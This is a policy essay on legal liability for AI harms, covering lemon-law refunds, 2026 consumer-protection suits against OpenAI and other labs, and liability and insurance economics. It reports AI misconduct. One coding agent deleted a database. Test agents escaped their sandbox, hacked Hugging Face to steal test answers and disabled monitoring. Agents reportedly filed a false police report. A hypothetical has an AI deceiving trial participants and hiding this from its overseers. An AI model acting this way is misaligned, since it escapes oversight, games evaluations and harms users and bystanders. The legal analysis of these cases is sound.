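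The fault must then substantially impair the agent's use, value or safety to the buyer. If the bookkeeper gives the agent 200 tasks a month, its failures rise from 10 to 40. If each takes 15 minutes to fix, she now spends ten hours a month on repairs instead of two and a half, and she has to check more of the work that looks correct. Most courts would probably call that substantial. An agent could also keep its 95% success rate while making worse errors, such as paying the wrong supplier twice a month. A sensible law would treat such errors separately, as California does for car faults likely to cause death or serious injury.

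The next element, a repair attempt, hardly fits AI systems. The difficulty is the same as with remote updates to cars, except that the bookkeeper has no workshop to visit instead. A law could start the repair period when she reports the defect and count the next update as an attempt, whether or not it was meant to fix her problem. It could also count 30 days of inaction by the developer as a failed attempt.

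A reasonable number of attempts is harder to define, because an update can fix one failure and cause another. A trained model's abilities depend on the same internal numbers, so training that improves its handling of invoices may make it worse at scheduling meetings. California's presumption requires four attempts at the same fault, if the fault is an ordinary one. If the May fix made scheduling worse, the developer could argue that the count starts again with each new failure, and so never reach four.

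California's 30-day rule works better because it adds up days out of service, whatever the faults were. The bookkeeper's agent kept running at 80%, so it was never out of service, but a law for AI could instead count the days below the promised rate, which would give her 91. The EU's directive reaches a similar result after one failed repair attempt. It refers to "a lack of conformity" that appears despite the repair, and that wording arguably includes a new fault.

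Replacement is easier for AI than for cars in one respect, because a developer can restore the version that worked before a faulty update. This would often serve the customer better than a refund. But the developer would have to keep paying to run an old model, and if the update had closed a security hole, restoring the earlier version would reopen it.

The refund is the easiest part to adapt. The law would deduct for the months before the first report instead of the miles driven before the first repair visit. The bookkeeper had three good months out of six, so the deduction is $1,200 × 3 ÷ 6, or $600, and she gets the remaining $600 back.

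| Rule | Calculation | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted lemon law | $1,200 − $600 | $600 |
| The same, with California's maximum penalty for a wilful violation | $600 + 2 × $600 | $1,800 |
| EU directive, if she ends the contract | 3 months × $200 | $600 |
| EU directive, if she stays and takes a price reduction | $600 × 15 ÷ 95 | about $95 |
| OpenAI's or Anthropic's current American terms | No warranty to enforce | $0 |

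The price reduction assumes that the agent's value is proportional to the number of tasks it completes. The buyer would argue that an agent she has to check all the time is worth much less than that. The directive also protects only consumers, and a bookkeeper who buys an agent for her business is not one. California's lemon law protects small businesses with up to five vehicles, and an AI version would need a similar rule because expensive agents are mostly bought for work.

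A lemon law does less for a monthly subscriber than for a car owner, who may have spent $40,000 on a car she cannot resell at a fair price. The bookkeeper could have cancelled in April and lost at most $200. The protection would matter more to someone who had paid for a year in advance or bought a household robot or a one-off package like Tesla's FSD.

### The refund ceiling

Suppose that in May, while trying to tidy the bookkeeper's files, the agent also deletes client records that cost $50,000 to rebuild. Her refund is still $600. Even if the law returned every dollar she had paid, she would get $1,200, or 2.4% of the loss, and California's maximum penalty on top would bring the total to $3,600. For any subscription, the most a refund can be is

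refund ≤ monthly price × months paid

The formula does not include the size of the harm. Under it, a free user can recover nothing, and neither can a bystander, such as the client whose records disappeared.

The ceiling also distorts the developer's incentives to fix faults. Suppose 100,000 subscribers could each claim $600 for the same three bad months. If all of them claimed, the developer would owe $60 million, whether the fault misaligned the columns in spreadsheets or deleted client records, provided that both counted as substantial. If only 2% claimed, it would owe $1.2 million and have less reason to fix either fault. The developer knows who reported the fault and when, so the law could require automatic refunds, which would also spare customers from needing a lawyer for a $600 dispute.

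Losses of this kind already happen. Kumar and colleagues describe an incident, reported in April 2026, in which a coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's entire database and its backups. Compensation for such a loss has to come from contract damages, negligence or a claim like India's deficiency in service. The EU's directive leaves damages to national law, and British law goes beyond a refund only in certain cases, such as damage to a customer's own files.

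### Which safety failures would it catch?

A refund right depends on the buyer noticing a fault, objecting to it and reporting it more than once. Much dangerous AI behaviour would not lead a buyer to do all three, though some would.

| Failure | Would a lemon law catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps overwriting or deleting the user's files | Usually | She notices, and the agent is worth less to her |
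| An agent reports unfinished tasks as done | Only if she checks | Her records show a success |
| A chatbot gives a dangerous medical answer once in 10,000 chats | Rarely | Hardly any user sees it twice |
| A chatbot flatters the user and encourages dependence | Rarely | She may like it |
| A model helps the user to defraud other people | No | It does what the buyer wants |
| A safety update makes the agent refuse more requests | Yes | The completion rate falls |

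In the last row, the law would work against safety. If a developer blocks risky actions and the agent's completion rate drops from 95% to 88%, customers could claim refunds for a change that protects other people. The law could exempt safety changes, but developers would then have a reason to attribute any decline to safety. It could also require test results that connect the change to a specific danger, though an arbitrator or a small claims judge would struggle to assess them.

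Developers could also avoid the law by calling a product unfinished. OpenAI already offers preview and beta features "as-is" and without warranties under its *Service Terms*. AI companies release many agents under such labels, so a lemon law that exempted previews would miss some of the systems most likely to fail. The law could instead apply to anything the developer charges for.

The reports might do more for safety than the refunds, because their usefulness doesn't depend on the subscription price. To start a claim, each customer would have to describe and date the failure, and the developer would have to keep the report. If the bookkeeper's client later sued over the lost records, 5,000 earlier complaints about deleted files would be strong evidence that the developer knew of the danger. A regulator could also search the reports for patterns that no single customer could see, as NHTSA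 does with drivers' complaints.

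## Can consumer protection suits change how AI is developed?

A state attorney general can sue a developer without having bought anything from it, whereas a lemon law protects only people who bought the product. Between June and November 2026, ten American states sued OpenAI, largely under their laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, as did the Canadian province of British Columbia. In November, four nonprofits used California's version of these laws to ask a judge to stop five companies from developing any new models. No court appears to have decided yet whether any of the allegations are true.

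### What an agency has to prove

Consumer protection agencies rely mostly on two theories, deception and unfairness. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead people acting reasonably, and that it concerns something that would affect their choices. Florida's test is nearly the same.

Because "likely to mislead" is enough, the agency doesn't have to find anybody who was misled, and California's licensing agency did not do so in its case against Tesla. Daniel Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, told the legal news service MLex (2026) that consumer protection statutes are most flexible when attorneys general use them, because the state can challenge a broad practice without tying its case to a specific consumer.

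The agency can prove that a practice is unfair without showing that anyone made a false statement. It has to show that the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. This test resembles the risk-utility test in product liability, but it also covers financial loss and applies whether or not a chatbot is a product.

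An unfairness claim can challenge how a developer trains a model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed users' harmful and delusional statements. According to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, in the lawyer's newsletter The Innovation Attorney, OpenAI traced the fault to a training reward based on users' approval, which had weakened the controls that kept the model accurate. An attorney general could argue that users could not avoid the harm because they could not see what the training rewarded, and that a more honest model would have kept nearly all the benefits. OpenAI could answer that it limited the injury by withdrawing the update after four days.

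States can also demand a penalty for each violation, up to $2,500 in California and, for willful violations, up to $10,000 in Florida. The total depends on what a judge counts as one violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson*, a California case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, the trial judge counted about 275,000 communications and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, or nearly $344 million. In 2022 an appeal court cut this to $302 million because the state had no evidence of what sales staff had said in conversation. It upheld the rest, although the state had not shown that any particular patient had relied on a particular brochure.

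### The FTC's cases and the Texas settlement

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated advertising by small companies. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the software performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn its past subscribers. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool only 53% accurate on general text.

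The agency has brought unfairness claims more rarely. In 2023 it alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology. A year later the FTC brought a case against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce detailed fake customer reviews, and obtained an order against that feature. Under new leadership, the agency cancelled the order in December 2025, saying that the complaint had not met the legal test and that the order burdened AI innovation.

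The FTC now pursues companies for false claims about AI but leaves them freer to sell tools that customers might misuse. In September 2025 it also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. That inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone. States have stronger financial remedies than the FTC, which usually cannot fine a company for a first violation, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it much harder for the agency to win refunds.

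Texas brought the first state case over the accuracy of a generative AI product. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals software that summarised patients' records for doctors and nurses, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces paid no fine and denied breaking the law. For five years, it had to either explain how it defined and calculated any such figure or hire an independent auditor to check it. It also had to tell hospitals about harmful uses it knew of.

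As with tests of a chatbot, supporting a rate this low takes about 300,000 error-free results in a row. If a nurse took two minutes to check each summary, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Few small companies will have done this, so a rule that makes them disclose their method also makes them test more or make weaker claims. The Texas settlement did not require Pieces to improve the software.

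A settlement can go further. In 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student lender, over a lending model that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs, and Mark Twain, Hold Companies Accountable for AI Use*, Earnest must test its models for discrimination, keep a yearly inventory of them, document its decisions and stop using two of the rules at issue. An order can easily identify a lending rule to drop, but a developer cannot remove a language model's tendency to flatter users in the same way.

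### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, contains ten claims against five OpenAI entities. Several of the claims are also against the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Four are under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, and public nuisance, a claim against conduct that harms the community as a whole.

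The deception claims compare what OpenAI told the public with what Florida alleges it knew or did.

| What OpenAI said | What Florida alleges |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | The free version does not check ages, and ChatGPT has given young users advice on suicide and drugs |
| A team working on the control of advanced AI would get 20% of its computing power | The team got 1–2%, mostly on the oldest equipment |
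| Safety is "core to our mission" | OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed, to launch a day before Google |
| GPT-5 is like a team of experts with doctorates | AI assistants, including ChatGPT, get about 45% of questions about the news wrong |

The computing pledge is the easiest of these to prove false because it contains a number. But Florida takes the 1–2% figure from a *New Yorker* article based on interviews, so it will need OpenAI's own records to prove it. Florida must also show that the pledge was likely to mislead ordinary consumers, and few people choose a chatbot by how its maker allocates computing power. The promise to parents plainly matters to the people who heard it, but it is harder to prove false because OpenAI can argue about what "helps keep" means. Courts usually treat statements as vague as "core to our mission" as boasting that no reasonable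 buyer relies on.

Florida also calls it deceptive for ChatGPT to say "I" and use emotional language, because that suggests it has human characteristics. To satisfy this claim, OpenAI would have to retrain the model or at least change its instructions, not just edit its website. In its unfairness claims, Florida similarly objects to features that encourage compulsive use and to the release of a product without adequate testing.

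Yet the orders Florida wants are mostly general. It asks the court to stop OpenAI from breaking the Act and misrepresenting the risks of ChatGPT, and to award damages and penalties. Its only detailed request is that OpenAI notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. Florida says tens of thousands of these children in the state use ChatGPT. If a court counted 20,000 children as one violation each, the maximum penalty, at $10,000 per violation, would be $200 million, about 0.02% of the $850 billion the state says OpenAI is worth.

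OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT's protections for minors include a tool that predicts a user's age, a more protective mode for anyone whose age is uncertain, and parental controls, according to Route Fifty's *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI's account contradicts Florida's description of a service with no gatekeeping, though predicting age is weaker than checking identity. The outcome will depend partly on when OpenAI introduced each safeguard and how often it works.

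In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy group EPIC welcomed the suit as proof that "No law has an AI exemption". Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, expects that even if Florida loses, the suit will guide other plaintiffs and show lawmakers which chatbot features they might ban.

### Eight more states, and the settlement they are copying

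On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share lawyers and that large parts of their complaints are the same. The states mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe and reliable when they were neither. They object to some of the same statements as Florida. They also object to OpenAI's use of its nonprofit origins as a sign of good intentions and to the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it gave its app. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law. The states say OpenAI made its models flatter users and imitate emotion so that people would depend on them.

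OpenAI replied that it had protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". It had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). That was two months after Florida sued and two months before the eight states did. Families had been suing for a year by then. Lawsuits may have pushed OpenAI to act, but the timing does not show which ones, if any, did.

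These suits follow the states' case against Meta. In 2023, 42 attorneys general sued the company, accusing it of misleading the public about the safety of its platforms for young people and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Meta settled for $942 million in August 2026. That is less than two days of its 2025 revenue, which was about $200 billion, but far more than any American agency has obtained over a chatbot. The settlement shows that states can get a large sum from a technology company without a statute written for its product.

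The case against OpenAI differs from the Meta cases in ways that help OpenAI. Only nine states are pursuing OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety for consumers, and eight of those have Republican attorneys general, whereas the coalition against Meta was broad. Instagram also stayed much the same during the almost three years the Meta cases took, but OpenAI retired several versions of GPT-4o, the model behind many of the worst conversations in Florida's complaint, in February 2026, before any state had sued. A court order about that model would now change nothing, so the states need orders about OpenAI's methods, such as how long it tests a model before release.

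The way the lawyers are paid may favor money over changes to how AI is developed. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, asked for approval to hire a private firm for the OpenAI case on a contingent fee, which is a share of whatever the state recovers. This lets a small office sue a very large company at little cost to taxpayers, but the firm gains more from a cash settlement than from a strict testing requirement. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the AI suits with those that almost every state brought against cigarette companies in the 1990s, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and changed how it marketed cigarettes. Those settlements were also large enough to raise cigarette prices.

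### Can consumer law reach a test?

Iowa's suit has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The count stems from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had detected it.

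In a letter of 3 August published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop all tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking until it could show they were under control. The last demand could reduce safety, because a developer that stops testing for dangerous hacking skills may release a model without knowing that it has them.

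Nobody had bought the models involved, which makes a consumer protection claim awkward. Alan Raul, president of the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex it was a "stretch" to apply these laws to a noncommercial test that did not directly affect consumers. He said a creative lawyer could make the argument but a wise judge would not accept it. Vivian Dong, of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, told MLex she thought a state could bring a false advertising case by comparing OpenAI's blog posts about safety with its actual practices, because safety is part of the brand it sells to consumers. Her organisation has since helped to bring the nonprofits' suit.

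California chose a version of Dong's approach. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges in the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, that OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped weeks before the attack. The state sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and under its public nuisance law, which does not require a consumer transaction.

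The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

The extent of the harm from the attack is disputed. A Hugging Face manager said in August that the agents had read no datasets, models or other user records, but according to a statement on the company's website, the agents accessed five customer datasets. Raul doubted that the damage was large enough for a good test of nuisance law. California responds that the danger lies in what such agents could do next time, for instance to critical infrastructure.

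The state wants a court to order OpenAI to end the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as violations, the maximum penalty would be $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). If the judge instead counted one misleading assurance to each of a million Californian users, the maximum would be $5 billion. An order to change its practices would matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty, but the possibility of a $5 billion penalty gives it a reason to settle.

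OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. By late August the company was already building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. Unlike OpenAI's own announcements, a court order could make those changes binding and let the state check them.

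### The nonprofits' suit to stop new models

On 12 November four nonprofits, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. They ask a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. They are not seeking penalties or money for the public.

The plaintiffs' claim uses the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff treat a breach of another law as unfair competition. They allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's use of property, such as computer systems, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). These are the usual elements of a public nuisance in California.

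The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists other incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. Agents allegedly got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall to see Georgia's vote counts. The nonprofits argue that the companies do not understand their own systems and cannot reliably control them, so the harm will grow as the models improve.

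The incidents are evidence that companies have failed to contain agents, which is a narrower claim than the one the nonprofits make. To justify stopping all new models, a judge would also have to find that no improvement in containment would be enough, and the evidence for that is mostly expert opinion about systems that do not exist yet.

The companies had not commented when the suit became public. They have several strong defences.

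Since a 2004 ballot measure, private plaintiffs have had standing under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Attorneys general do not have to show such a loss. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from these models, which may be enough for standing. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy, apart from any work on the lawsuit. Each nonprofit would still have to show that it diverted resources because of each company's conduct, rather than because of general concern about AI.

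California courts can decline to grant an order under this law if it would make them do the work of a regulator or decide complicated economic policy. An appeal court did so in 2001 in a dispute about how health plans pay hospitals. A ban on new models would raise similar problems, because the judge would have to decide whether a small update counts as a new model, how to monitor five companies, and what evidence of safety would lift the ban. The companies will also say that California's legislature has already considered the risks of frontier AI and chose to require disclosure. That argument is weakened by the fact that a law requiring companies to publish their safety plans does not declare their conduct lawful.

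Congress has passed no statute that blocks such a suit. Kelley Drye notes that Congress dropped a proposed ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill in 2025. That December, President Trump ordered the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The companies could argue that one state's judge should not settle a question of national economic and military importance. They could also argue that an order against publishing a model would restrain speech in advance, which American courts almost never allow.

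The full ban is therefore unlikely, but a judge could order something smaller, such as independent checks on test environments. If the case survives the first motions, the nonprofits could also demand internal records from all five companies. A state suing only OpenAI cannot easily find out whether its competitors have the same failures, as Pusateri says they do.

### Do these suits teach companies to say less?

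Suppose two developers each test a new model for one week. The first has publicly promised to test every model for at least a month, and the second has said only that it takes safety seriously. A state can prove that the first deceived the public, but it will struggle to prove anything against the second, which did no more testing. The first developer can avoid this liability in future by testing for a month or by deleting the promise, and deleting the promise is much cheaper.

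A company's honest admissions of risk can also be used against it. Florida quotes a 2023 OpenAI report acknowledging that its model might give advice on committing crimes to argue that the company knew of the danger. California relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring. The nonprofits base much of their case on executives' warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that things go "really, really badly". After reading these complaints, a cautious company lawyer could advise against publishing either promises or warnings.

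The figures of 27 and 80 incidents are an example of how this could work. OpenAI published some of its failures, and California now uses the gap between the two figures against it. A company that had published none would have avoided that comparison, but not the claim that it ran dangerous tests.

This objection has several answers. Deception law also covers omissions, so a developer can still be liable for keeping quiet about a known danger to its users. The states' investigative powers make silence less useful, since the higher number came from OpenAI's answers to investigators. And many customers, especially businesses, will not buy from a developer that says nothing about safety.

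Disclosure laws address AI development more directly than consumer protection suits do. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain incidents. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois and New York have passed transparency laws that were not yet in force when OpenAI's agents escaped.

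These laws leave large gaps. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because the reporting duty is aimed mainly at incidents that injure or kill people. Developers must also publish a framework, but they write it themselves and can choose modest commitments they are sure to meet. The threat of deception suits gives them another reason to do so.

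The objection is therefore strongest where a company can choose whether to disclose something and how precisely, as is still true of most of what developers publish about their testing. A legislature could weaken the objection by specifying what developers must disclose, such as the number of days of testing, the failure rates found and every escape from a test environment. A developer could then avoid reporting an embarrassing figure only by improving it or by lying, and the attorney general could sue over the lie. Legislators could also limit the use of required incident reports as evidence in suits for damages, though this would make it harder for people hurt in those incidents to prove their claims.

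## When does paying for harm afterwards fail to prevent it?

Most successful suits against AI companies end in a payment for harm that has already happened. These payments make future accidents less likely only if companies expect to pay and take more care as a result. Economists have a simple model of when payments have this effect.

### How much care is worth paying for

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that might cause one serious accident. It can spend an amount x on care, such as testing, monitoring or a later launch. The accident would do harm worth L, and its probability, p(x), falls as spending on care rises. Together, care and accidents cost society on average

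x + p(x)L

The best level of care minimizes the combined cost of care and expected harm. Some risk remains, because beyond that level another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of harm. The economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2005) that a company under strict liability pays for both its care and the harm it causes, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also best for society.

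For example, suppose the chance of an accident is p(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + x), where x is the developer's spending on care in millions of dollars. If the developer spends nothing, the accident is certain. Spending $1 million cuts the chance to 50%, and spending $4 million cuts it to 20%. If the accident would cost $100 million, the total of spending on care and expected harm is smallest when (1 + x)² = 100, so the developer spends $9 million and leaves a 10% chance of an accident.

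Real developers do not always pay for the harm. Injured people may never sue, or may lose, so the developer pays only with some probability q. It also cannot pay more than it has, an amount W. It then minimises

x + p(x) × q × (L or W, whichever is smaller)

| Developer's position | Harm if the accident happens | Average payment after an accident | Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Total cost to society |
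|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pays in full | $100m | $100m | $9m | 10% | $19m |
| Pays one time in 4 | $100m | $25m | $4m | 20% | $24m |
| Pays one time in 25 | $100m | $4m | $1m | 50% | $51m |
| Always pays in full | $10bn | $10bn | $99m | 1% | $199m |
| Always pays, but has only $100m | $10bn | $100m | $9m | 10% | $1,009m |

A developer with $100 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster than a $100 million one, because either would take everything it has. It therefore spends $9 million on precautions in both cases, although the larger disaster would justify spending $99 million.

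A court can correct for missed suits by multiplying damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the developer has to pay. If the developer pays only one time in four, an award of $400 million for $100 million of harm brings its average payment back to $100 million and its spending on prevention back to $9 million. California's lemon law can have a similar effect, because a penalty of twice the damages triples what a manufacturer owes, which would make up for two in three owners not suing. But a larger award helps only as far as the company can pay it. If this developer has $200 million, its average payment is $50 million and it spends about $6 million on prevention. If it has $100 million, it can't pay more than the original damages, so the multiplier changes nothing.

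In this example, negligence law preserves the incentive to take care better than strict liability does when victims don't always collect. Suppose a court treats $9 million as reasonable care. A developer that spends that much owes nothing after an accident, while one that spends less risks having to pay the full $100 million. If victims collect one time in four, the developer's cheapest option below the court's standard is to spend $4 million on care and an average of $5 million on damages, which saves nothing. If victims collect more often than that, the developer spends the full $9 million on care. Under strict liability, the developer takes less care as soon as some victims fail to collect.

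Under a negligence rule, the court has to know the right standard of care and whether the developer met it. It can check that a developer ran a test, but it can hardly tell how carefully the staff read the results. Shavell points out that a company that meets the standard doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the risky activity. A developer with a reasonable filter has no financial reason to count the remaining injuries when it decides whether to offer its chatbot to another hundred million people.

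### Liability or regulation

A government can also tell companies in advance how much care to take. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in a law journal in 1984), Shavell compared this approach with liability on four factors: who knows the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they can escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works best when companies know more about the risk than officials do. AI developers usually know more, since they hold the test results, logs and records of past failures. But they know much less about their products than a toolmaker knows about its tools. OpenAI, for instance, was not the first to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face. An agency that inspected every developer could also notice patterns that no single company can see.

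Large developers can pay for many individual injuries, which favours liability for those. For disasters, ability to pay favours regulation.

A company's chance of escaping a suit also depends on the kind of harm. Parents who find a chatbot's messages on their dead son's phone know whom to sue, but someone who loses her savings to a fraudulent email doesn't know whether an AI model wrote it, or which one.

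Liability is usually cheaper to administer than inspection, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while inspectors have to check everyone. This reasoning works for car drivers, because there are millions of them. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so supervising them might cost less than the lawsuits, some of which take engineers years of work.

Shavell thought the law had mostly divided the work sensibly, leaving ordinary accidents to lawsuits and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. AI can cause harm of both sorts. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell also found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, because regulators can misjudge the risk, while companies can escape suits or be unable to pay.

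### Harm too large to pay for

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any one company can buy. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have survived by raising new money, or their investors might have pulled out.

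Anthropic's valuation has risen far above the figure of about $60 billion that Trout used. In November 2026, the company sold shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). But market value reflects the profits investors expect, not the cash a company holds, and a disaster caused by Anthropic's own model would destroy much of that value just as victims were filing their claims.

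Anthropic warned those investors in its share-registration statement, first published on 26 October, that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Anthropic kept the warning in its amended filing of 10 November, which the Irreplaceable Education Fund cites in its suit to stop new models. Companies list remote risks in these documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder suits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is. The claim about insurers' capacity is plausible, however. Trout puts the surplus capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion, and a single trillion-dollar disaster would use up nearly all of it.

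Insurers are already pulling back from covering much smaller AI losses. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers, such as AIG, have permission to use an exclusion but say they have no current plans to do so.

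AI developers cannot buy much insurance for themselves either. CSIS notes that OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, and that specialist AI policies for other businesses stop at $25–50 million. Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

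Insurers can cover a thousand warehouses because unrelated fires rarely all happen in one year. But if thousands of companies rely on the same model, a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also have little basis for estimating the size of a typical claim. CSIS's examples range from C$812, for a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

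How these insurance exclusions affect safety depends on the company's wealth. Insurance normally weakens the incentive to take care, because someone else pays, unless the insurer inspects its customers and charges careless ones more. Without insurance, a rich developer bears its own losses and so has more reason to be careful, but a poor one leaves its victims unpaid and has no insurer checking how it works.

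Trout does not think inability to pay is the main reason developers take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident. He blames the race for market share, overconfident founders, and the fact that competitors benefit from one company's safety research without paying for it. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risk, still sees a large role for insurers because he expects that they can also correct these other problems.

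In the model, competition for market share also reduces care. A developer that delays a launch to run more tests may lose customers to a rival. The company counts that lost business as a cost, but society loses much less because the customers still get a product. If $1 of useful care costs the developer $4 once it counts lost business, it will buy $4 million of care in the example instead of $9 million, even if it always pays for the harm. Care falls by the same amount when victims collect only one time in four. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that holding back a model for further testing could hurt its competitive position.

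Trout would require the main developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. LawAI, a research institute, compares such an insurer to one that covers a whole neighbourhood against fire. Each homeowner ignores the danger that his house poses to the others, but the insurer covers them all and so has a reason to make every house safer. An insurer of all the large AI developers would likewise gain from safety research that no single developer wants to fund. Developers are unlikely to set up such an insurer voluntarily, and Trout would not let them meet the requirement by insuring through their own subsidiaries.

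### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, starts from the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in events too large for anyone to compensate. His paper *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes punitive damages in near-miss cases, where an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been catastrophic. A court could then charge a company for risking a disaster it could never pay for.

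In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the AI that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so the compensation comes to $10 million, which the company can easily pay.

But the case has also shown that the company released a system willing to deceive it. Suppose the jury finds that this release carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average:

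0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would add that sum, $20 million for each participant, as punitive damages. The company would then pay for the risk of a disaster whose damages it could never have paid if the disaster had happened.

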